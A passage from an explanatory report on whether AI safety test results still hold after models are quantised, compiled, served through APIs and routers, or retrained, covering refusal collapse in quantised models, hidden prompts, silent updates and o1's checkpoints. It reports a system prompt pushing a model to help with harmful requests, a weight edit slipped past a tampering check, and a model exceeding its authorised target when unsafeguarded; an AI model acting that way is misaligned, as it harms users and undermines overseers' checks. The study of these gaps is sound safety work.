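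Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways. In every pairing, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so a correction factor would not make it reliable to infer safety from quality.

The size of the collapse depends on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar used both a text-matching rule and a *judge*, a second language model that labels each answer. By the judge's labels, the largest change in any GPTQ version was 51 points, not 68. In the Q3_K_S format it was 8.2 points, below the study's threshold of 10, so the one hidden danger in that format is a weaker case than the others. A different judge, Claude Sonnet 4, later relabelled 11,470 answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9 per cent of them, and all ten cases stayed in the same category.

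Kadadekar's results and advice for each format follow. "Rejected" counts the versions that failed the study's combined safety checks, including some whose quality had also dropped.

| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Rejected | Largest change in refusal, by the judge (points) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | Review only |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | Review only |
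| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | Lowest level for review, not an automatic pass |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | Caution, model by model |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | Caution, model by model |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus the near miss | 3 | 16.4 | Caution, model by model |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 | Test safety directly |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 | Test safety directly |

The top three rows show no failures, but they contain only sixteen versions. By the calculation used for the cart, sixteen successes rule out only failure rates above about 17 per cent. Even this overstates the evidence, because the sixteen versions come from six models and are not independent.

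Kadadekar also proposes a screening index to decide which versions need a direct safety test. Models tend to refuse in stock phrases, but the versions that refused less often gave longer refusals with more varied openings. The index combines four measures of this drift. With a cut-off of 0.10, it flagged all ten problem versions for direct testing and classed 23 of the 45 quantised versions as low risk.

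That result is weaker than it sounds, because Kadadekar set the index's weights and cut-offs on the same 45 versions. Leaving out one version at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same result, but this check kept the four measures and the cut-offs fixed. Ten out of ten is also statistically compatible with a true detection rate of 72 per cent. A single measure, the number of different openings per refusal, caught nine of the ten. A developer also needs the model's answers to harmful prompts to calculate the index, and once they have those, most of the work left in a direct refusal test is labelling them. Kadadekar presents the index as a way to prioritise tests within this one set of models. It would need recalibrating for larger models, other languages or longer conversations.

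Inspecting the models' internals did not help either. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. This direction stayed almost parallel to its counterpart in the original model in every quantised version that Kadadekar probed, including those that had largely stopped refusing.

The study tested none of the largest commercial models, so it provides little evidence about them, and it used language models rather than people as judges. The refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions, and a model with one billion weights may not be much help. But the study supports well its narrower conclusion that a stable quality score doesn't justify skipping the safety test.

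### Different bytes and different behaviour

Quantising the same weights on two machines can produce different files, so people can't always check a downloaded model by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) quantised one 16-bit file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, with the same release of llama.cpp on an Apple computer with an Arm processor and a Linux computer with an x86 processor. The two machines also used different compilers. For three of the four formats tested, the machines produced different files. Each machine reproduced its own file exactly in ten repeats, so the difference was not random.

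The cause is a difference in rounding. For these three formats, llama.cpp searches for the scale that gives each block of weights the smallest error, and the search repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds a third. On the Apple machine, the compiler fused the multiplication and addition into one operation that rounds once, whereas the other machine rounded after each step. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0 if the computer rounds the product to 1.02 first, and to 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. When two candidate scales are nearly tied, a difference that small can decide between them, and the choice affects the whole block. The fourth format, Q8_0, doesn't use this search, and its files matched.

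The compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off` disables the fusion. With it, all four formats came out identical on both machines. A llama.cpp contributor had already reported the cause and proposed the setting, and Liu and Tsai confirmed it independently. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made the setting the default.

The setting had almost no effect on quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), for one model in one format, Q4_K_M. It was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without, a 0.06 per cent difference that is too small to distinguish from zero. Perplexity is a quality score, so given Kadadekar's results, we can't infer from it that refusals stayed the same. But only 0.22 per cent of the weights differed between the two files, most of those only slightly, whereas quantisation itself rounds nearly every weight.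 It would be surprising if such a small, undirected change made a model stop refusing, and a paired test on harmful requests could easily check this.

Model files can differ even when the models behave the same. In one Q8_0 rebuild, the two processors stored different codes for blocks in which every weight was zero. The value was zero either way, so comparing the files would have flagged a difference between two models that compute the same thing.

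Small differences can also have large effects if somebody chooses them deliberately. Liu and Tsai edited the weights that score a single word, making each edit too small for their statistical tampering check to count. The altered model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The number and size of the changed weights therefore don't limit what a deliberate change can do, although they provide some information about accidental differences.

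If a quantised file exactly matches a rebuild from the original weights, it is what the quantisation recipe produces, but the model may still perform badly. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 quantised models from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five suspect files from the original weights, and all five rebuilds matched the published files exactly, so the files had not been corrupted. For one model, adding calibration data to the recipe raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks, depending on the format. Safety evidence can carry over between matching files only if somebody has tested one of them.

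Users can seldom make the comparison anyway. Developers increasingly sign their original weights cryptographically, but the signature doesn't cover a quantised file that somebody else makes from them. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found no record in any of them of the compiler and settings used to produce the files. They also found that one publisher's "Q4_K_M" files for several models kept some parts at a higher precision than the standard recipe does, with no mention of this in the accompanying descriptions. Once Liu and Tsai copied that recipe and used the right compiler setting, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on the x86 machine. Test results for one "Q4_K_M" file may therefore not apply to another publisher's file with the same name, because it may have been made with a different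 recipe.

### Certifying a compiled model

Li and colleagues turned the paired test into a method for certifying compiled models. They compared original image classifiers with the versions compiled by TorchInductor and Nvidia's TensorRT. The method adds random noise, up to a fixed size, to a picture, runs both networks on the result and records whether their labels differ. It repeats this with fresh noise until it can accept or reject the claim that the networks disagree on at most 1 in 1,000 noisy versions of that picture. If it reaches its limit on the number of trials first, it leaves the case undecided.

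They applied it to 20 pictures from each of 21 tasks, with both compilers, for a total of 840 instances. The method certified 817, left 19 undecided and rejected 4, using a median of 13,312 noisy pictures per instance.

Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one picture, under one kind of noise, with both networks running in one fixed set-up. That set-up includes how many pictures the chip processes at once, and changing this number occasionally changed a label under TensorRT. The certificate limits how often the two networks disagree, but not how often they are wrong. Because the noise is not a sample of what a camera would see, the certificate does not bound *d* for the operational profile. Each verdict also has a risk of error, and at the study's usual setting of 1 per cent, the guarantee would permit about eight wrong certificates among 840.

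A disagreement rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high, as it was for the hospital's cart. For one classifier compiled with TorchInductor, 48 of 50 pictures passed at that level, but only 1 passed at 1 in 10,000.

The noise makes the test much more sensitive to small faults, because most ordinary pictures lie far from the boundary between two labels and the noise moves them closer to it. Li and colleagues deliberately altered the weights in one layer of a compiled network by 20 per cent. This changed only one label on 1,000 ordinary test pictures. Around the 30 pictures they checked with noise, it raised the disagreement rate from about 2.5 to 21 in 10,000, and the method rejected 16 of the 30.

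The results also depend on which pictures the engineers choose. Li and colleagues reproduced two compiler faults that TensorRT users had reported. The first made the compiled network resize images more crudely, which changed 52 of 10,000 ordinary predictions, and the method rejected the network on all 30 pictures. The second changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions, yet the method rejected the network on only 21 of 30 pictures, left 6 undecided and certified 3. Those three certificates may well be correct, because the fault did not affect inputs close to those pictures. But a developer who had checked only those three would have shipped a network that changed about one prediction in five, while an ordinary comparison on a few dozen pictures would almost certainly have exposed the fault. Engineers need a broad comparison on realistic inputs as well as one near the boundaries.

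### Predicting how a quantised robot will perform

As with the cart, recorded inputs alone can't show how two versions of a robot's controller will compare in use. Running every quantised version through complete tasks is slow, so Xu and colleagues looked for a faster way to predict the result. They replay a fixed log of observations through the original and quantised models and average the difference between their actions. To interpret that average, they first run a few quantised versions through full simulated tasks. They note the largest difference among the versions that performed acceptably and the smallest among those that clearly got worse. They accept a new version if its difference is at or below the first figure and reject it if it is at or above the second. If the difference falls between the two, they make no prediction and run the full tasks.

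In a test on 28 new versions of two control models, the method accepted 13 and rejected 8, and all 21 predictions matched the results of the simulated tasks. The other seven included some versions that performed well and one that lost 33 percentage points, so a version with an intermediate difference may lose little performance or a lot.

The thresholds apply only to the model and tasks that produced them. One model lost 5.4 points of task success at an average difference of 0.0154, while another lost only 0.5 points at 0.0179.

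Xu and colleagues also ran 450 trials on a real robot arm that picked up cups and coloured cubes. Before the trials, they sorted the versions into those whose movements differed from the original's by less than 2 millimetres on average and those whose movements differed by more than 6. All the versions that differed by more than 6 millimetres did significantly worse than the original. One picked up the cup in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 19 of 20 for the original. None of the versions that differed by less than 2 millimetres did significantly worse, but there were too few trials to show that they were as good as the original. A 3-bit version picked up the cup in 17 of 20 trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 percentage points below the original's to 11 points above it.

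An average can hide a large error at the moment the gripper closes. The log may also lack situations that only the quantised controller would get into. The study also measures task success rather than harm, which is a problem for a safety claim. A robot that stops short of the cup and one that knocks it over both count as failures, so engineers would have to calibrate the method against harm before using it for a hazard assessment.

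### Which conversions need full safety tests

The simplest policy is to convert the model first and run the safety tests on the result. This takes little extra effort for a developer who deploys one version, and it avoids the question of whether the original model's test results apply to the converted one. That question becomes relevant when one model has many versions. Liu and Tsai found a publisher offering 23 quantised types of a single small model, and few publishers will run a complete set of safety tests on each.

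If a file matches a tested one bit for bit and runs on the same software and hardware, the model itself needs no new test. A paired test is usually enough if the weights keep their precision and only the compiler or processor changes, or if a tested quantisation recipe is repeated on another machine. Compilers have introduced real faults, so this test should not be skipped. It should compare the behaviour that the safety claim is about, such as braking or refusing, and include borderline cases. If it finds more disagreements than the claim allows, the engineers should run the full tests again.

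It is less clear how much testing a model needs after quantising to between five and eight bits. The GGUF results support starting with a paired test, provided it compares refusals and other safety behaviour directly instead of quality scores. But these results come from a handful of small models, so a developer whose model could cause serious harm if it stopped refusing should still run the full tests. Developers should also run them if nobody has examined the quantisation method or the family of models they are using.

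A model converted to four bits or fewer needs the full safety tests. Some 4-bit versions behaved almost exactly like their originals, but others lost most of their refusals, and only testing their behaviour reliably told them apart. For robots and vehicles, comparing the original and converted models on the same recorded inputs can rule out bad versions early, but engineers need live trials before they accept a version.

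A publisher with 23 versions of a model can't test only the one with the fewest bits per weight and treat it as the worst case if the versions were made with different methods. In Kadadekar's results, refusal fell by 14 points in a 3-bit GGUF version of Llama 3.2 1B and by 68 points in the 4-bit GPTQ version.

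## Running a model as a service: prompts, filters, routing and unannounced updates

Most people who use a large language model use one that runs on another company's computers. Customers' programs send it text over the internet through an *API*, an interface that lets one program call another. Suppose the hospital with the linen cart also gives its staff an assistant that answers questions about medicines. The hospital writes the program, but a hosted model produces the answers. Before the launch, the hospital reads the model developer's safety report and tests the assistant with a few hundred questions. Some months later, a nurse asks it about a dose.

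The service looks up the model name in the nurse's request, and a router sends the request to one of several groups of machines. Software there places a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions, in front of her question. An input filter checks the text, and the machine processes it together with other customers' requests. The model scores the possible next words, and the software picks one, which is called *sampling*. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete. An output filter checks the answer before the nurse sees it.

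Operators can change each of these steps without altering the weights. So *d*, the probability that the deployed system fails where the tested one would not, can be above zero even when nobody has retrained or converted the model.

### Names that point to changing models

The name in the request may be an *alias*, which the operator points at whichever version it currently recommends, or it may be the identifier of a *snapshot*, one fixed version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, a study of what model companies disclose after a release, followed the alias `deepseek-chat`. The name stayed the same for nineteen months while DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind it, moved it through ten documented releases. A customer who tested `deepseek-chat` in the first month and never altered a line of code would have ended up using versions that they had not tested. (New releases usually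 involve further training, which changes the weights as well.)

DeepSeek at least published the changes, and Google and Anthropic also warn customers that the model behind an alias can change. Requesting a snapshot is safer, but a snapshot identifier normally fixes the model, and the operator may still be free to change the prompts and filters around it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) locates the problem in the link between an identifier and the configuration that a claim was about. The hospital's trial results may be accurate even if the name no longer refers to the system that produced them.

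### The same name on different machines

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can offer the model under its usual name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers on one list offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Customers often reach such providers through a router like OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of them. The providers may store the weights at different precisions, with the effects described in the previous section. They may also differ in whether they let the model reason at length before it answers.

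To find out whether providers serve the models they advertise, Parikh (*Forty Questions*, 2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. The models mostly gave the same answers, but a model that gives an unusual answer tends to give it again. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model among the 94 in 92.5 per cent of attempts.

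Parikh then questioned 96 *endpoints* on OpenRouter, each one provider's version of one of 13 open models. The answers from 92 endpoints matched the advertised model. One endpoint that claimed to serve Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma 4 when asked, and the bills reflected Gemma 4's way of dividing up text. Another matched the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh could not resolve the remaining two.

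Outright substitution therefore seems to have been rare on OpenRouter that month. The method is coarse, though, because it only finds the nearest of 94 models, so two endpoints can match the same model and still behave differently. A more sensitive comparison flagged 22 of the 96 endpoints as different from other providers of the same model, including 18 that had matched the model they were named for. The reasoning setting accounts for some of the differences. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so on 38 per cent of calls. A safety test run on one of the 11 would be weak evidence about the three that never reasoned. One-word answers about sounds and desserts also can't show whether two endpoints refuse the same requests.

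A case study from June 2026 compared a Google model's refusals through two routes. The researcher sent 100 harmful requests to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` directly through Google and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, with the same wording, system prompt and visible settings. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible even when a request was harmful, so the results don't represent ordinary use. Eleven other language models graded the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied with 57 per cent of the requests through OpenRouter and 12 per cent through Google. The gap persisted in a second run three days later.

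OpenRouter offered two routes, labelled with the names of two Google services, and the researcher next fixed which one each request used. Both routes returned the same dated version identifier. A stricter measure counted compliance by a tag that the model attached when it agreed to a request. On that measure, the model complied with 27 of the 100 requests through one route and 2 through the other. In a control where both halves of the comparison used the same route, the two rates were equal, at about 19 per cent, so the method had not produced the gap.

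Nearly all of the difference in compliance between Google's route and OpenRouter's came from requests of medium severity, such as fraud, piracy and computer intrusion. By the tag, OpenRouter's route complied with 55 of 85 such requests and Google's with 5. On the 14 most dangerous requests, which included explosives and poisoning, OpenRouter's route complied with 2 and Google's with 1. Fourteen requests are too few for a reliable rate, but a tester who had used only those would probably have concluded that the two routes behaved the same way.

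The study could not identify the cause, since a hidden prompt, a setting or different weights would all fit the results. It also does not establish that Google runs two different systems under one name, because OpenRouter supplied the route labels and nobody outside can see exactly what it forwards. The researcher calls the result an existence proof rather than an estimate of prevalence, since it covers one model name, one router and 100 prompts. The study gives the hospital a reason not to treat a model's name as proof of which system it is using, but does not show how often relying on the name would be a mistake.

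### Instructions that the customer does not see

The hospital writes its own system prompt, where it might tell the assistant to quote doses only from the approved list. The developer, the provider or the router can add more text without showing it to the hospital.

Parikh found traces of such text in the bills. Services charge by the *token*, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The question "What is today's date?" was billed as 12 input tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7. This hundredfold gap is too large to come from differences in how the models divide text. Grok 4.7's count was 1,235 tokens higher on every message, and from the second call on, the service retrieved most of the extra tokens from a store of text it had already processed. The same long passage therefore precedes every question. Parikh could not read it or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter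 had added it.

A bill can reveal text only if the service charges for it. Four OpenAI models gave the correct date although the service billed only 11 tokens for the question. A model has no access to today's date unless something supplies it, so they must have received it without it appearing on the bill.

Hidden instructions may well make a model safer, but they weaken the safety evidence if they are present in use and absent from the test, or the reverse. One provider of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, added 19 tokens to a question sent without a system prompt, but only one token when the caller included a system prompt. This suggests that the provider adds a default prompt, which the caller's own prompt replaces. An outside tester who sends this provider questions without a system prompt is therefore testing a configuration that the hospital, which sends its own, never uses.

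Even a bland prompt can have measurable effects. When Parikh put "You are a helpful assistant." in front of the one-word questions, the method identified the right model 6 to 9 percentage points less often. Those questions weren't about safety, so the result doesn't show that the prompt changes refusals, but it is a reason not to assume that an ordinary prompt has no effect.

An input filter is usually a separate, smaller program that looks for forbidden requests before the model answers. In the case study, Google's platform blocked one request about a biological weapon before the model returned anything, while through OpenRouter the model itself wrote a refusal. The first result is evidence about the filter and the second is evidence about the model, but a tester who records only whether the user got help would score both as successes. If the operator later loosens the filter, the first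 result no longer applies, though the second may.

### Requests that share a chip

A chip runs a large model more efficiently if it processes several requests at once, so services collect waiting requests into a *batch*. Batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, and it can affect the answer. The software may add numbers in a different order for a batch of 32 than for a single request, which causes the same kind of small rounding differences that compilers cause.

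A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, is set to zero. Testers often use this setting so that the software always picks the word with the highest score, and they may expect identical answers. In earlier work that Parikh cites, the large open model Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts at temperature zero.

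Most of these differences are harmless changes in wording. Kadadekar's *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examines whether some turn a refusal into compliance. Its four studies, all run at temperature zero, pair safety prompts, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks, with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. The ordinary questions show how often answers change for reasons unrelated to safety.

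The first study ran three small models, with one to three billion weights, at batch sizes from 1 to 32 and scored 31,410 answers. Automatic scoring showed the verdict changing with batch size on 0.51 per cent of safety prompts and 0.14 per cent of the others. Kadadekar reviewed 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real. The other 46 were scoring errors; the software could, for example, count a reworded refusal as a changed verdict. The correction lowers the rate to about 0.16 per cent, though it depends on a single reviewer.

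That is more than the 1 in 1,000 that the hospital's engineers could rule out when they compared two versions of the cart's network. But the two figures aren't equivalent. Kadadekar used many prompts close to the line between refusing and complying, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Also, only changes towards the unsafe answer add to *d*.

Kadadekar's two studies disagree on the direction of the changes. In an audit of the first, 26 changes went towards the unsafe answer and 18 towards the safe one, a split that chance would often produce. The second study extended the comparison to 15 models and 127,224 records, and found 159 changes from complying to refusing and 81 from refusing to complying. Answers to safety prompts were also no more likely to change than answers to other prompts. The rate varied from zero to 2.39 per cent between models, and the type of safety training did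 not predict it. Models whose wording changed most with the batch also changed their refusals most, so a developer could use unstable wording as an easily measured warning sign. This larger study relied on automatic scoring, which had produced many false changes in the first one.

In a third study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight, varied the other requests in the batch, and found no overall effect on safety. However, the study could only have detected an effect of 4.7 percentage points or more, and server records confirmed in only 22.1 per cent of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 changes that occurred, 28 were towards the unsafe answer. This imbalance deserves attention, but with so few changes and so little confirmation that requests ran together, it is not enough to base a policy on.

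In the last study, Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose verdicts had appeared to change and ran them again on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. In the standard mode, 22 verdicts changed. In a mode that performs the arithmetic the same way whatever the batch size, no verdicts or wording changed. This is good evidence that the order of arithmetic caused the changes on that software and chip. None of the four studies tested large commercial models or temperatures above zero.

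Kadadekar recommends first checking quantisation, which has much larger effects than batching, and then testing refusals at the batch setting the service uses. For the hospital's assistant, batching is a minor concern compared with the route or the system prompt.

Above temperature zero, sampling changes far more answers than batching does. In the case study's two runs through OpenRouter, both at a temperature of 1, the model agreed to 57 of the 100 requests in each run, but its decisions on 36 requests differed between runs. Testing each request once can therefore give a fairly good estimate of the overall rate of agreement but little evidence about any single request. If a model agrees to a particular harmful request one time in fifty, a tester who asks once will nearly always record a refusal, but a user who asks fifty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer.

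### Filters on the answer

The output filter reads the answer and may block it. Its strictness can differ between two companies that serve the same weights. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default and that OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. If the hospital ran its trials on Azure and then moved to OpenAI's API, its trial results would reflect protection that the assistant no longer had. If it moved from OpenAI's API to Azure, the new filter might block the answer to a legitimate question about a fatal dose, even though the assistant had answered that question in the trials.

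Developers also publish results from models tested without their filters. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The 48 per cent figure helps in judging Sol's own tendencies, but it is not the rate that customers of the safeguarded service should expect.

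### The harness around the model

So far the nurse has asked a question and received an answer. Suppose the hospital develops the assistant into an agent that looks up patients' records, checks for drug interactions and works through a long list overnight. The agent needs a *harness*, the software that feeds the model its inputs, gives it tools and manages its memory. The harness also determines what the model can use from its earlier work at each step.

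The harness, the software through which a model is run, can greatly affect its test score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of about $26,000 with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

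The harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning setting did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation.

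A model's score is therefore a result for the model and harness together, but people easily forget the harness when they repeat the number. TNW reports that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from a different harness, Standard. The comparison implied that Astra scored nearly thirteen times as much as Sol, but on the Standard harness it scored about eight times as much.

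These scores measure puzzle-solving, not safety. But hazard assessments often include a claim that a model can't do something dangerous. If the assessors test the model in a harness that discards its reasoning, and a customer runs it in one that preserves it, the customer's agent may succeed at a dangerous task that the assessors' agent failed.

### Changes that nobody announces

Abraham and Bucknall call a change to a deployed system a *silent update* if it materially affects the system's behavior and the operator doesn't publicly disclose it. Adding a safety filter this way counts even if the model's weights stay the same. Eight of the nine developers they examined keep public release notes, but only two of the nine use them to flag safety-relevant changes.

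Outsiders can sometimes detect unannounced updates by repeating a test. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that tracks which of more than 400 social issues several OpenAI and DeepSeek models refuse to discuss. They found evidence that the system can detect changes in company policy, including some the companies had not announced.

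The June case study also repeated its test on the dated version identifier that OpenRouter returned. In five runs over twelve days, the model agreed to 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19 out of 100 harmful requests. Chance explains some of this variation. When 36 decisions differ between two runs, the totals could easily differ by about 12. The rise from 35 to 39 is well within that range, but the fall from 57 to 19 is not. Something in the service very probably changed while the identifier stayed the same.

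In this instance the model became less willing to help with harm, but the earlier result was still out of date. A customer who wasn't told about the improvement would have no reason to expect to be told if it were reversed. Repeating a test can show that behaviour has changed, but not which component caused the change. The hospital would need to know the cause to decide which of its other results still hold.

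### Tracing a published test to the system in use

The hospital relied on the developer's safety report as well as its own trials. To apply the report to the nurse's answer, the hospital needs a *chain of custody*, a record that lets an outsider connect the published result to the system answering now. Two audits from 2026 found no complete chain in what companies make public.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on up to 29 questions about public documents and ordinary API access. They also scored seven hosting services. Their main counts for the nine developers are as follows.

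| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results as numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list of the versions that its aliases currently point to | 2 |
| The exact version that its safety tests used | 1 |
| A way to trace an API response back to the tests of the version that produced it | 0 |

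OpenAI's detailed GPT-5 report gives safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Customers can request dated versions such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report doesn't specify which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic is the only developer that named the exact version, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

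The zero in the last row partly reflects a demanding standard. To meet it, an outsider would have to confirm from public information that the weights, system prompt and filters all match those in the test, and the version name in an API response is only the provider's own statement. The standard is at least partly achievable, since the hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents. Outsiders could try to fill the gap with their own tests, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported it.

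*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) and found that none met its criterion for a full chain of custody. The criterion required a versioned name for the system that the developer evaluated, a customer-visible identifier for the served version, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows earlier claims.

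The paper also reports four small probes of deployed systems. Behaviour varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated queries. The form of the answers also varied; for example, a model changed the subject instead of refusing. Without a public link between the served system and a tested one, an outsider can't tell whether such variation appeared in the developer's tests or arose afterwards.

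The two audits address nearly the same question and share much of their vocabulary, including the phrase "silent updates". *Silent Updates* does not cite the ICML paper, and it is not known whether the two share authors or data. Their agreement therefore shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

Both audits also measure only what companies disclose. A developer may keep internal records of which weights, prompts and filters were used in each test and which are now in service. Abraham and Bucknall state that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. An inspector with access to such records might be able to link the tests to the deployed system in an afternoon, but the hospital lacks that access and has to trust the developer that the report describes the model its nurses are using.

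## Later versions of a model: checkpoints, further training and learning in use

The hospital's trust could be misplaced even if the developer keeps perfect records, because the developer may have tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. Training often continues while the tests run. Customers may then train the model further, and some systems keep learning from the people who use them. Most of these changes are small, and they are usually meant to improve the model. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on how far the effects of a small change spread.

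### Why a small change can have distant effects

Changes to ordinary code can also have distant effects, but an engineer can trace which parts of a program use the edited lines and retest those parts. She can't trace the effects of further training on a neural network this way. Each weight contributes to decisions about many kinds of input, so training on one kind also changes the network's response to others.

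Suppose the linen cart keeps braking for laundry bags on the floor, and the supplier retrains its network to ignore them. In a much simplified version, the network's last step scores whatever is ahead on three features: how low it lies, how much of it is cloth, and how clearly a face or limbs are visible. It multiplies these scores by weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 and brakes the cart if the sum exceeds 0.5. Training on the bag lowers each weight in proportion to how strongly the bag shows that feature. The first two weights fall to 0.2, but the third stays at 0.6 because a bag has no face or limbs.

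| Object ahead | Low | Cloth | Face or limbs | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry bag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Standing visitor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Patient lying face down in a gown | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |

The cart now ignores the bag and still brakes for the visitor, but it no longer brakes for the patient. The drop in each score depends on how much the object has in common with the bag. Multiplying the two objects' matching features and adding the results gives this overlap. It is 2 for both the bag and the patient, so their scores each fall by 0.4. The visitor's overlap is 0.5, so its score falls by only 0.1.

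In a real network, training produces the features as well as the weights, and many features have no name, so nobody can list the overlaps in advance. The overlaps also make training useful. A network trained on images of a few hundred wheelchairs can recognise a new one because it resembles the others.

The retrained cart will pass if the supplier checks it with bags and walking people. The probability *d* that the new cart fails where the old one would not may be tiny across all demands but close to 1 when a patient is on the floor.

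Language models also learn through training to refuse harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that this safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, with nothing to isolate it. Further training for an unrelated purpose can therefore weaken it.

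### The checkpoints of OpenAI's o1

During training, developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the model's weights at particular moments. A developer who wants results from a long test by launch day has to start it on a checkpoint that may not be the final one.

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report published on 5 December, described its tests as covering "the full family of o1 models" and warned that the model in production might perform slightly differently. Two weeks later OpenAI (2024) added a passage naming two checkpoints, `o1-near-final-checkpoint` and `o1-dec5-release`. OpenAI ran its tests of refusals, jailbreaks, false statements and bias on the release version. It used the near-final version for external red teaming and for the tests under its Preparedness Framework, which rate a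 model's potential to cause catastrophic harm. The card does not cover a further improved o1 that OpenAI launched on 17 December, before it added the passage.

OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the base model had not changed and the later training had brought only incremental improvements in following formats and instructions. This would be a good argument for treating the two versions as equivalent for the purposes of the tests if following instructions had little effect on the results.

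OpenAI's hacking tests may have understated what the released o1 could do. The tests used challenges from hacking competitions, where the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. With twelve attempts at each challenge, the version of o1 that OpenAI tested solved 46 per cent of the high-school challenges, 13 per cent of the university ones and 13 per cent of the professional ones. The older o1-preview had solved 50, 25 and 16 per cent. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following. If that is right, the released o1 would probably have scored higher, because its later training improved instruction following.

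The gap also appeared in a set of machine-learning competitions. With ten attempts at each, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37 per cent of them, 13 percentage points more than the near-final version of o1 that was tested. On a test of repairing real software, however, the two were almost level, with o1-preview scoring 41.3 per cent and o1 40.9 per cent.

Readers noticed the low scores before OpenAI named the checkpoints. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon explained that the company had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and added that the tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities. Zvi objected that a test on a weaker model can't certify a stronger one.

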